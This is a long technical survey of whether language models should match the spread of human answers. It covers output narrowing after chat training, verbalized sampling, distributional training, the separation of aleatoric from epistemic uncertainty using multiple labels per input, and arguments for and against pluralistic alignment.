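If α equals β, every probability is squared and then rescaled, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5.

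A small experiment by West and Potts fits this explanation. They had people judge short poems in four contests, and the base model's poems won every contest for originality but none for pleasantness. Overall preference correlated moderately with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) and almost not at all with originality (−0.08).

Preference training can't be the only cause. Jang and colleagues found the same narrowing in a Mistral model whose developers describe only instruction tuning. *NoveltyBench* attributes the narrowing to training on one response per prompt, but a model can learn a varied distribution from single responses, as it can with next words. This training would cause narrowing only if the responses were more uniform than people's ordinary answers or the model learned individual examples too closely.

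### Changing the settings or the prompt

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, but in the word associations it makes answers less like people's as well as more varied. Sometimes it barely helps. For some of the stated probabilities, GPT-4o's highest-scoring answer was more than 14 points above the next. Jang and colleagues calculate that a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, while the service allows at most 2.

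Asking a model for a different answer each time, with its earlier answers still in the context, works better. In *NoveltyBench*, this brought all three models roughly to the human level of variety, while rewording the prompt or asking for unique answers helped only slightly. But people often give the same answer as one another, and a model told to avoid its earlier answers won't reproduce those repeats. West and Potts saw a similar problem when they asked for ten random numbers at once. A random list usually contains repeats, but the chat models most often gave a list with none.

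Asking a model for several answers with their probabilities can preserve the proportions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this verbalized sampling. Jang and colleagues used much the same method for the survey questions and reduced the distance from the public's answers from 0.46 to 0.22. GPT-4o could therefore describe a distribution of opinions much better than imitate one through repeated answers. Users who need separate simulated people can instead change the wording and the order of the options at each call, which reduced the error by 21 per cent.

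However, the stated probabilities may not add variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did no better than asking for all the answers at once. Verbalized sampling is easier to use with short answers than with stories, since the model must write out every candidate. *Sample What You Say* (2026) instead trains models so that their separate answers follow the distributions they state.

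### Training on human distributions

Some training methods aim for variety in general. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that keeps good but rare responses during preference training and another that trains on many valid outputs. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a one-billion-parameter Llama chat model to match the proportions of human responses directly, using the same kind of formula as the GPT-2 training on Provo.

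The first dataset had about 1,500 multiple-choice questions on public opinion. After training, the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers was 0.13 on questions left out of training, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the dataset. Choosing the best single temperature reduced the distance only to 0.17. Training on one topic usually helped with others, especially closely related ones such as politics and trust in institutions.

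The second dataset came from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer open questions. When asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers. Training lowered the average TVD on new questions from about 0.74 to 0.67, so the distribution of the model's answers was still far from that of people's answers. The share of questions on which none of the model's answers matched a human one fell from about 30 to 20 per cent.

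Training on *Family Feud* also damaged the model's creative writing. The trained model broke off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without their punchlines, such as "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" Its jokes were more varied than the original model's, which were mostly of one kind. Training on the opinion questions did not appear to change free writing, but it lowered scores on a general knowledge test, while training on *Family Feud* raised them.

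The most likely cause of the unfinished jokes is that the model learned to stop early from the *Family Feud* answers, which are only a few words long. Jo's experiment can't confirm this because, unlike the Provo training experiments, it didn't include a model trained on equally short answers without the human proportions.

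## Can human references separate an open question from a model's ignorance?

A model may divide its probability evenly among three answers because the question has three good answers, or because it has not learned the only right one. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two medical questions. People with type 1 diabetes lack insulin, so a model asked which hormone they lack is missing a fact if it gives a third each to insulin, cortisol and dopamine. Type 2 diabetes has several treatments, including metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors, so a third for each of these could be a reasonable forecast of what people would answer. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart takes information from outside the model, some of which human references can provide.

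### Two readings of a probability

Baan and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to read a model's probabilities, which correspond to the two meanings of "calibrated". The probabilities can be read as confidence, which helps a system decline questions it would probably get wrong, or as the share of people who would give each answer, which helps it represent the views of a population. An even spread is a reason to decline only under the first reading.

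The readings agree when a question has one right answer that everyone knows, or when annotation guidelines deliberately remove disagreement by telling everyone to apply the same view. They differ when people can reasonably give different answers.

Baan and colleagues call it "limiting" to rely on a single distribution both to represent variation among people and to show when the model's probabilities are unreliable, though they don't claim that one distribution can never do both. They want the model's probabilities to represent the variation, and a separate tool, such as a second model trained to predict errors, to show when those probabilities are unreliable. One of their reasons is that standard training finds one set of probabilities that fits the data and gives the model no way to represent doubt about them.

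Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation based only on a model's probabilities can show how far they are from the true distribution. For any prediction over K answers, the divergence is 0 if the true distribution matches the prediction. But the least probable answer has a predicted probability of at most 1/K, so if that answer is the only right one, the divergence is at least log K. The same even three-way split could therefore have a divergence of 0 or log 3, about 1.1.

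### A second doctor's opinion

Two labels per input can separate an open question from a model's ignorance for a group of inputs. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) explains how, using the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 50 per cent to every scan in a large group. The scans may all be ambiguous, so that doctors split evenly on each one. Or half of them may clearly need a cast and the other half clearly not, and the model can't tell them apart. If one doctor labels each scan, half of the labels are "cast" either way, however many scans the researchers collect. If two doctors label each scan independently, the results differ:

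| Labels for one scan | All scans ambiguous | Even mix of clear scans |
|---|---|---|
| both "cast" | 25% | 50% |
| one of each | 50% | 0% |
| both "no cast" | 25% | 50% |

Most real groups would fall between these extremes. Let p be the share of doctors who would say "cast" for a particular scan, and m the average of p over the group. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) gives the split as

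m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is aleatoric, because it comes from disagreement about the same scan. The variance is epistemic, because it comes from differences between scans to which the model gives the same probability. The probability that two doctors disagree about a scan is 2p(1 − p), so half the disagreement rate estimates the aleatoric part. If pairs of doctors disagree on 30 per cent of the scans in the group, the aleatoric part is 0.15 and the epistemic part is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. The square root of 0.10 is about 0.32, so the true shares typically differ from the model's 50 per cent by about 32 percentage points.

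The algebra is the same as for separating variation between people from variation within one person, except that scans take the place of people. "Epistemic" here means only that the model gives the same prediction for several inputs even though people's answers differ from one input to the next. This causes the grouping loss described earlier.

The method depends on independent labels. In DailyDialog++, replies that one annotator wrote as alternatives differ more often than independent replies would, so the calculation would count some of a model's ignorance as openness in the conversation.

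A recent test with a similar aim can't separate the two groups of scans. In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) considers models that report a distribution over possible probabilities. A model passes if, among inputs for which it reports the same distribution, the outcome's frequency matches the average of that distribution. For either group of scans, a model could pass by reporting "certainly 50 per cent" or "0 or 100 per cent, equally likely", since both average 50 per cent. Hoarau proves that when a model passes, the spread of its reported distribution adds no information about the outcome beyond the average. The test needs only one label per input, so it can't detect whether people disagree about the same input.

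### Training a model on pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) had already worked out the case of two labels in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They train a model to predict two people's answers to the same input, and let it use the first answer when it predicts the second. They call this cheating, like a student looking at someone else's paper. Seeing the first answer should change the second prediction only if the model had something left to learn about how people answer that input.

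Their example is a coin. If a model has learned that the coin is fair, it gives heads a probability of 0.5 before and after seeing one toss. Now suppose it can't tell whether the coin lands heads 90 or 10 per cent of the time, and both are equally likely. It still starts at 0.5, but one head makes the first kind of coin much more likely, and the probability of a second head rises to 0.82. For an answer y, the expected squared error in the model's probability is

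p(y) × [p(y again | y came first) − p(y)].

For the biased coin this is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5), or 0.16. Its square root, 0.4, is the distance from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1. Johnson and colleagues prove that the formula is right on average if the model's predictions about pairs are calibrated.

They tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photos that more than 50 people each sorted into ten classes. They trained models on random pairs of these labels and compared them with other methods, including an ensemble that treats disagreement among its eight separately trained networks as a sign of ignorance. A harder version scrambled the centre of each photo and added extra classes. The table compares the squared error that each method predicted with the actual squared distance from the share of annotators who chose each class, for the better of the two pair-trained models.

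| | Original task, predicted | Original task, actual | Harder task, predicted | Harder task, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

Both methods were about equally close to the annotators, but only the pair-trained model estimated its own error well. The ensemble's networks agreed just as much on the harder task, where they were much farther from the annotators. Agreement among similar models is therefore a poor guide to whether people agree.

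If an input already has references, the energy distance can directly estimate the mismatch between the model and people, at least on average over many inputs. Training on pairs is useful for new inputs, which have no references.

### What more than two labels add

Two labels per scan give the average and variance, across a group of scans, of the share of doctors who would say "cast", but different groups can have the same average and variance. Suppose that in one group, 25 per cent of doctors would say "cast" for half the scans and 75 per cent would for the rest. In another group, doctors would split evenly on three quarters of the scans, all say "cast" for an eighth, and all say "no cast" for the remaining eighth. In both groups the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.0625. Three labels per scan can't distinguish the groups either. With four, all the labels would be "cast" for 16.0 per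 cent of the scans in the first group and 17.2 per cent in the second, so it would still take thousands of scans to be confident of the difference.

Ahdritz and colleagues call their ideal *higher-order calibration*. For each input, the model outputs a mixture of distributions, such as "half at 25 per cent and half at 75 per cent". The model is higher-order calibrated if each mixture it outputs matches the actual mixture of human distributions across all the inputs that get that output. With two possible labels, k labels per input are enough to recover the first k moments of the mixture, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ, where p is the chance that a doctor labels a given input "cast". This works because p² is the chance that two doctors both say "cast", p³ is the chance that three do, and so on.

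A model that is calibrated for sets of k labels may still be wrong about the full mixture. In terms of total variation distance, Ahdritz and colleagues show that this adds an error of at most

number of classes / (4√k).

With two classes, the limit is 0.16 for ten labels per input and 0.05 for a hundred. With ten classes, the limits are 0.79 and 0.25. These are worst cases, and some questions can be answered with far fewer labels. For example, two labels per input are enough to estimate the average of p(1 − p), but estimating the average entropy takes more.

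The guarantee holds on average over the inputs that receive the same report. If half the scans in a group are ambiguous and half are clear, a calibrated model reports the correct mixture for the group but doesn't identify which scans are clear. Ahdritz and colleagues consider this averaging inevitable in a sense, because the model doesn't distinguish the inputs in the group. A doctor using the model for one patient therefore gets a statement about similar-looking scans, not about that patient's scan alone.

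They also tried their method on CIFAR-10H. They sorted the photos into 100 groups by the model's top class and its confidence, and used half of the photos to learn each group's mixture. Using more labels per photo improved their estimates of people's disagreement on the other half, with a clear benefit beyond two labels. The photos with the most epistemic uncertainty were mostly unusual, such as those of objects at odd angles, but easy for people to identify. The photos with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mostly low-quality. One of these, of a cat held by a person, seemed clear to the researchers but had divided the annotators.

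### Why free text is harder

The difficulties grow quickly with the number of possible answers. Ten classes allow 55 different pairs of labels, while a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 500,500. With that vocabulary, each context needs more than 62,500 guesses to bring the worst-case error below 1, the largest possible distance, but the Provo Corpus has only about 40 per context.

When replies are whole texts, two people's replies would nearly always differ and so count as a disagreement, whether the question was open or the model just hadn't learned the answer. Researchers can group replies by meaning to get repeats, but what counts as disagreement then depends on the grouping. They also need groups of inputs with the same prediction. Ahdritz and colleagues had to use rough groups even with ten classes, and it's less obvious which conversations belong together when a model produces a different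 distribution of replies for each.

Johnson and colleagues tried the pair method on an artificial text task. They trained a small language model to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with one of many true statements, for example about whether the digit is even or how it is spelled. The model may give a statement a low probability either because it hasn't learned the digit or because there are many other ways to respond. To distinguish these two causes, they divided the statement's probability by its probability after the model has seen the same statement as another person's answer. If the model has learned the digit, the ratio should be close to 1.

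The model had not learned digit 2,506. It gave "Sure, that's six" a probability of 0.8 per cent at first and 3.2 per cent after seeing that statement, a ratio of 0.25. The ratio was 0.09 for a statement that the digit is spelled "seven" and 0.53 for "That's an even number". These ratios are plausible as a guessing model's chances of being right. Half of all digits are even, for example.

When the predictions are calibrated, the ratio can't exceed 1, and the chance of a false statement is on average at most 1 minus the ratio. The share of false statements was usually within this limit. But some ratios were above 1, and in rare cases reached about 10,000, typically when the sampled statement was malformed. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of making calibrated predictions over all pairs of texts. The task is also unusually favourable, because one true statement often reveals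 the digit, and the digit determines which other statements are true. Knowing one person's reply to the message about the parcel helps much less in predicting another person's reply.

### Uncertainty scores when several answers are valid

Most uncertainty methods for language models don't use human answers. A widely used one, *semantic entropy*, samples several answers and puts two in the same cluster if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one answer. The score is the entropy of the clusters' probabilities.

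Tomov and colleagues show why entropy can indicate a model's error on questions with one right answer. The model's divergence from the truth is then the negative log of the probability it gives to that answer. If entropy is high, no answer has a high probability, including the right one. Low entropy is less conclusive because a model can be confidently wrong, but a model that performs well on average can't make this mistake often. Neither argument holds when a question has several valid answers.

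To test this, they needed questions with known answer distributions, so they adapted two existing datasets. The first, AmbigQA, contains questions with more than one interpretation. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) quote one that asks what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, to which both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are valid answers. The second, *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), contains 2,042 questions that are clear but have several right answers, such as who judged the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*.

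Tomov and colleagues estimated the answer distributions for these questions from English Wikipedia rather than by asking people. They counted how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with key words from the question, and used another model to check that the passages stated the relevant fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" they found 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. For a question about a princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna. This method produced distributions for 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

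The counts agreed well with counts from other large text collections. This agreement supports using them as Tomov and colleagues intended, to estimate what a model would learn from text. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge, however, that nobody has shown that models approach this distribution even with unlimited data. The agreement also doesn't show how people would answer. Wikipedia may mention heat and oxygen about equally often even if most people asked for one component would say "oxygen".

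The researchers then checked how often each uncertainty score correctly identifies which of two questions has the larger divergence from the Wikipedia distribution. Chance is 0.5. TriviaQA, the comparison dataset, lists a single answer per question. The results for semantic entropy were:

| Model | TriviaQA | MAQA questions | AmbigQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
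| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B, chat version | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, chat version | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Tomov and colleagues describe the performance as close to random, which fits MAQA better than AmbigQA. An ensemble of three models did no better, scoring 0.50 or 0.51 on MAQA. On the most ambiguous questions, many uncertainty scores tended to be higher when the model's error was lower. That makes sense, because when the reference distribution is nearly even, a model with a wide spread is closer to it than a confident one.

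However, divergence from Wikipedia is an odd measure of ignorance. If a model answers "Elsa" 99 per cent of the time and "Anna" 1 per cent, and both are right, its semantic entropy is only 0.06. But its divergence from the Wikipedia shares is about 0.88, so by this test it still has a good deal to learn. Because chat models often repeat one popular answer, some of the poor results may come from questions on which the model was never wrong.

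### The same questions in three forms

*Why Don't You Know?* uses a more familiar target, whether the model's answer is right. The questions again come from MAQA, and the researchers wrote three versions of each to avoid comparing different sets of questions. One original question asks for the two main factions in the English Civil War. They changed it to "Name one of the two main factions", so that either is correct. Another version has only one right answer, and a third leaves out so much context that nobody could answer it without asking for clarification. GPT-5 drafted the changes, and human annotators checked every question, which left 539 sets of three.

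The study tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1. The score measures how well a method ranks answers so that a system can reject the wrong ones first. It is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. These are averages over the five models:

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 |
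| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 |

All 16 methods did worse on average when several answers were right, though seven scored slightly higher with Qwen 2.5 14B. The decline also appeared in a limited test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, so it isn't confined to small or old models.

A score of 0.429 is still well above chance, unlike most of the results on the MAQA questions with Wikipedia counts. Much of the difference is probably due to the different targets. Here, the model that nearly always answers "Elsa" counts as correct, so its low entropy is a good sign. Yang and colleagues also found that entropy remained useful when they asked models to list all the right answers. On questions about world knowledge, entropy's score for separating right from wrong answers fell from 0.72 to 0.64 for one small model and stayed at 0.69 for another, where 0.5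 is chance. Having several valid answers therefore makes errors harder to detect, but it doesn't make uncertainty scores useless for detecting them.

When questions lacked context, the models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. An open question can therefore go unnoticed when the answers vary little, as well as be mistaken for ignorance when they vary widely.

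*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) tries to separate a question's openness from a model's ignorance by sampling answers to several clarified versions of the question. It counts the average spread within each version as epistemic uncertainty and any additional spread across all versions as aleatoric uncertainty. This works for "What is a date?", which can be clarified as a question about a fruit or about an appointment. It works less well for a request to name one drug for type 2 diabetes. That request is already clear, so the variety of valid drugs would remain within each version and count as ignorance.

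### What people's answers would add

People checked the questions in *Why Don't You Know?*, but nobody collected independent answers to each one. Such answers would show which questions are open in practice. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that uncertainty scores predict errors better on unambiguous questions, and that telling the error predictor which questions are ambiguous improved its results. The scores barely helped identify ambiguous questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, semantic entropy ranked an ambiguous question above an unambiguous one only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the model's internal activations.

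Human answers could provide this information even when each person notices only one meaning. If some people take a question about dates to mean the fruit and others the appointment, their answers together show that the question is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite an estimate that about 16 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA are also ambiguous, although researchers use the dataset as if each question had a single right answer.

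References don't have to include every good answer, however. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) proposes asking a judge whether each of a model's sampled answers is adequate, and reporting the share that pass. The example is again "What is a date?", and the table applies the idea to three invented models:

| Model's answers | Semantic entropy | Share judged adequate |
|---|---|---|
| half about the fruit, half about an appointment | 0.69 | 1 |
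| all about the fruit | 0 | 1 |
| all the same nonsense | 0 | 0 |

Semantic entropy can't distinguish the second model from the third, and it makes the first look the least reliable. The judge identifies the third model's nonsense but gives the first two models the same score. Human references would show that the second model leaves out a meaning that many people have in mind. A judge is still useful alongside the references, because it can accept a good answer that none of five people gave.

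### When people don't know either

Unless the people who disagree about a question know enough to answer it, their disagreement doesn't show that the question is open. Suppose half of a group says that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou and the rest guess other cities. Two people from the group will often disagree, so the X-ray method would count the question as partly aleatoric, although it has one right answer. The total variation distance from the group's answers would be 0.5 for a model that always says "Ouagadougou" and 0 for a model that gives the same mix of right and wrong answers as the group.

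Collecting more references from the same population only gives a more precise estimate of its confusion. Agreement can mislead too. If every doctor in a hospital makes the same mistake about a kind of fracture, their labels agree, and a model that repeats the mistake appears to have nothing left to learn. Johnson and colleagues suggest asking two experts for each label, which makes ignorance a less likely cause of disagreement. For factual questions, researchers could also let people look up the answer or say that they don't know. Any remaining spread would be better evidence of an open question, but it would no longer represent what people in general would say.

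## Should a model vary as much as people do?

The argument for human variability as a standard is that a language model is a model of the text people write. People write different texts for the same input, so a good model should produce those texts about as often as people do. Giulianelli and colleagues apply this conclusion to a text generator if we regard it as "a good model of human production". They also accept that more or less variability than people show may be desirable in some applications.

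### What the argument assumes

Datasets with several references per input show clearly that people's texts vary, but it is less certain that a language model is a model of human text. This is true of a base model, whose training favours giving each word a probability that matches its frequency in real writing. Wagner and Abend argue that later training replaces this task with what they call response prediction. Reward training scores one response at a time, so without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring response every time.

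The input can change the task too. Wagner and Abend compare the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" with a question about which word is most likely to follow it. The probability of "are" after the unfinished sentence should equal its share in real text, but if "are" is the most common continuation, its probability as the answer to the question should be close to 1. People who answer such questions still vary, as the Provo students did, but a model that copied the variation in their answers would usually predict worse than one that always gave the most likely word.

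The last step depends on what "good" means. A weather simulation that leaves out storms is a bad model of the weather, even if people dislike storms. Similarly, an accurate model of human writing may reproduce things its users would rather avoid.

Another argument, based on fairness, doesn't require a model to imitate writing. Baan and colleagues (2024) want a model's probabilities to represent people's different perspectives, partly so that systems treat people fairly. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) go further and call preserving human variation an end in itself (German *Selbstzweck*). The fairness argument is a reason to preserve differences in values and interpretation, but not mistakes.

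### Mistakes among the references

Suppose three of ten translators misread a sentence. A model that matches them will mistranslate it 30 per cent of the time. Anyone who needs a correct translation would be better off with a model that makes the mistake less often than people do.

One reply is that the standard should cover only legitimate variation. *Human label variation*, a term from *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), means disagreement that arises because people see things differently or because several answers are plausible. The paper accepts that some disagreement is labelling error, so the reply works only if researchers can tell error from legitimate variation.

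Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate labelling errors from real disagreement in 500 ChaosNLI items. Four annotators labelled each item and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label they chose. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

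One item says a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece. Annotators judged the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. One called it correct, one called it incorrect, and two chose neither. The first two later rejected their own reasons, which left "neither" as the only valid label. But two other annotators still accepted the reason for "incorrect", so people can also disagree about what counts as a mistake.

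Over the whole dataset, this review removed 129 of 878 labels. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, which means much of the disagreement remained. The average fell to 1.28 under a different rule, which kept a label only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted a reason for it. Both rules can make errors because annotators can miss their own mistakes or give in to someone else's argument.

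Deleting rare answers would not have worked as well. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers had chosen them. Only 35 of the 100 least popular labels were errors, and annotators stood by the other 65. Ranking by the other annotators' judgements found 47 errors in the top 100, and GPT-4, which also saw the reasons, found 46. *EVADE* (2025) tests whether language models can both write and check the reasons.

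Translators could review one another's work in a similar way. The references that competent translators still accept on reflection are a better target for a translation tool than everything they write. But someone studying how readers misunderstand sentences would want to keep the mistakes.

Error probably accounts for less of the disagreement when people judge which of two responses is better. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two datasets of such judgements. People disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements purely to error.

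### Whose variability?

Suppose a sample is half British and half American, and everyone is asked which date "03/04" means. The British say 3 April and the Americans say 4 March, so the answers split 50–50 even though nobody is unsure. If the context shows that the date comes from a British letter, a model should say 3 April every time. For this reason, Baan and colleagues acknowledge that treating human answers as a single distribution is a simplification.

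Pooling can also hide a model's mistakes. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups. In one, 80 per cent of people choose answer A, and in the other 20 per cent do. A model swaps the two groups' shares. Its pooled shares are still 50–50, like people's, so its total variation distance (TVD) from the pooled answers is 0, but its TVD from each group's answers is 0.6.

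The usual reply is to treat the group as part of the input and compare the model with each group's distribution separately. To test a personalised model, Giulianelli and colleagues even suggest collecting several texts from one person. *PolyAlign* (2026) applies a similar idea to situations, training models to respond more like people do in settings such as open chat or task-oriented dialogue.

This answers the objection in principle, but smaller groups leave fewer people from whom to estimate each distribution. A model may also exaggerate the differences between groups when a prompt names one. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether naming the group brings the model's answers closer to that group's real answers. They also recommend including questions on which the groups hardly differ, where naming a group should barely change the model's answers. Even a correct description may not narrow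 the likely answers much. For example, a model that is told a writer is British can predict the writer's date format but not their view of a new tax.

Someone still has to choose which population a model should match, and collecting more data won't settle the choice. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) ask "Who is the target distribution?" for general assistants such as ChatGPT. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. A model that estimates public opinion should keep the survey's proportions, while a tool for public debate might deliberately give more space to neglected arguments.

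### An assistant is not a crowd

A company that reviews thousands of a model's conversations may find a wide range of views, but *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that no single user encounters that range. Each user sees only a few answers, which depend on what that user has said, including any opinion they have expressed.

Wagner and Abend give the example of a model that answers "Is Earth flat or round?" in proportion to a survey of American adults. About 80 per cent of its answers would be "round", 10 per cent "flat" and 10 per cent "not sure", so the model would tell one user in ten, with full confidence, that the Earth is flat. Even if all three opinions were legitimate, each user would hear only one. Wagner and Abend prefer a single answer that states what most people believe, what the evidence supports, and that a minority disagrees.

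They also accuse Baan and colleagues (2022) of confusing the share of annotators who choose an answer with the probability that it is correct. This criticism is fair when someone uses these shares to measure confidence in a fact, but weaker when the aim is to describe how people answer.

Matching human variability can also make a model less useful when some answers are better than others, because users may want the best answer every time.

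A defender of the human standard can reply that it applies to a model's probabilities, not to the answer the user sees. Baan and colleagues describe a text classifier as a set of probabilities combined with a decision rule that picks one answer. The probabilities can be 0.6 and 0.4 even if the rule always picks the first answer. A program can still use the 0.4 to decide when to mention an alternative or ask the user for clarification.

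Research on *pluralistic alignment*, which aims to make AI systems serve people with different values, offers other options. Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds:

- *Overton pluralism* means presenting all the reasonable answers, possibly in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the range of publicly acceptable ideas.
- *Steerable pluralism* means being able to answer faithfully from a given perspective.
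- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a stated population does, which is the same as calibration to human uncertainty.

Sorensen and colleagues see a use for each kind, but they list several weaknesses of the distributional kind. A distributional model often repeats common opinions, even harmful ones, though a filter for reasonable answers could help. Its randomness is also a drawback where its behaviour needs tight control. Jo, who trained a model to match human proportions, accepts that the other two kinds may be equally valuable in other settings.

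Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found evidence that chat training reduces variety between answers and increases it within each answer. They sampled five answers to each of 434 short questions on controversial topics from both the base and chat versions of a small Llama 2 model. The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no", while the chat model presented both sides much more often. The chat model's five answers were also more alike, and they averaged 412 words, up from 37 for the base model. On 50 other open questions, most of the content that only the base model mentioned was unhelpful.

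Some of the narrowness of chat models may therefore be harmless, because each answer contains more. These are old models, however, and GPT-4 judged both the helpfulness of the answers and how much of their meaning the chat model covered. The finding also doesn't apply to every task. A 412-word answer can give both sides of an argument, but one story can't contain all the plots people would invent for the same prompt.

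Overton pluralism risks false balance. An answer that gave the flat Earth half its space would mislead readers about the evidence. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring both the share of human-supported views that a model mentions and the share of its views that people support, because a model could raise the first number by listing everything. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views. Only four of the 29 papers that Wu and Bodhwani could classify by aim and population tested Overton pluralism, and none tested it for separate countries or social groups.

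### The right spread, the wrong texts

DialoGPT's replies to the marriage proposal varied about as much as people's, but several were unacceptable. Giulianelli and colleagues concede that a model could pass all their distance tests even if people would reject every one of its likely responses.

This is a problem with the tests more than with the standard. A model with exactly the human distribution would write unacceptable replies only as often as people do. But no real model matches it exactly, and a close match can still include serious failures. Suppose a model answers as people would 99 per cent of the time, and the other 1 per cent of the time writes abuse that nobody would write. Its TVD from people is 0.01, yet a service with a million conversations a day would produce 10,000 abusive replies.

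Individual outputs therefore need to be checked separately. Yang and colleagues' in-boundary rate is a partial check. It counts the outputs that are close to at least one human text, but an embedding can place an incoherent reply near a sensible one. Giulianelli and colleagues suggest replacing the distances they use with measures of quality, such as toxicity or readability. A model needn't match the human level of toxicity, since rudeness in people doesn't justify the same rudeness in a model.

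### Uses that need human variability and uses that don't

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests by the kind of variety a user would find meaningful. The first two columns of the table follow the paper's categories, and the third applies the arguments above.

| Request | What can usefully vary | Should the variation match people's? |
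|---|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | nothing | no |
| How many divisors does 196 have? | the method, but not the answer | no |
| Roll a make-believe six-sided die. | the number | no, each number should be equally likely |
| Name one Spanish-speaking country. | which correct answer it gives | only to imitate people |
| Tell me a riddle. | the creative elements | people are a useful benchmark |
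| What is a good Mother's Day gift? | the views or perspectives | only to show what people would say |

In a small study, 11 people used these categories to judge whether pairs of responses differed meaningfully, and 11 others judged the same pairs without them. The two groups' majority judgements correlated at 0.90. This suggests that the categories capture differences people notice, but not how much variety they want.

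The human standard fits best when the purpose is to simulate people, for example to try out a survey before paying respondents. The simulation then has to reproduce the spread of people's answers as well as the average. Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, asked people and language models to rate tweets that differed in the spelling of one word, such as "nvr" and "never". Both rated how formal each tweet was, how careful its writer seemed and how old the writer might be. The models' ratings generally correlated strongly with people's, but the distributions differed. Nguyen and Rosseel think models could help with pilot studies if researchers confirm the results with real people.

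Models of reading and writing also need to reproduce human variability, including hesitation and error, because they are meant to explain it. The relevant population may then be readers or writers, who don't always choose the same words.

For creative work, the human range shows what a model leaves out, but there is no reason to stop at the human level if users want more variety. Some users may want less, such as a novelist who prefers ten suggestions in one consistent style. Yang and colleagues, who measured how much of the human range models cover, say that broader coverage "is not automatically desirable" and leave the decision to researchers and the communities concerned.

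A system that represents public opinion should match the proportions of people's answers, but a low overall distance doesn't guarantee that it includes every common opinion. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group's answers divide 70–20–10 and a model predicts 70–30–0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, yet the model leaves out an opinion that one person in ten holds.

Factual questions and most medical or legal advice call for a different standard. A patient wants the treatment that the evidence supports for their case, not one drawn at random in proportion to how often doctors prescribe it. Disagreement among qualified doctors is still worth reporting, because it may affect whether the patient seeks a second opinion. For such cases, Xu and colleagues point to the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling when judges disagree and publish the dissenting opinions with it.
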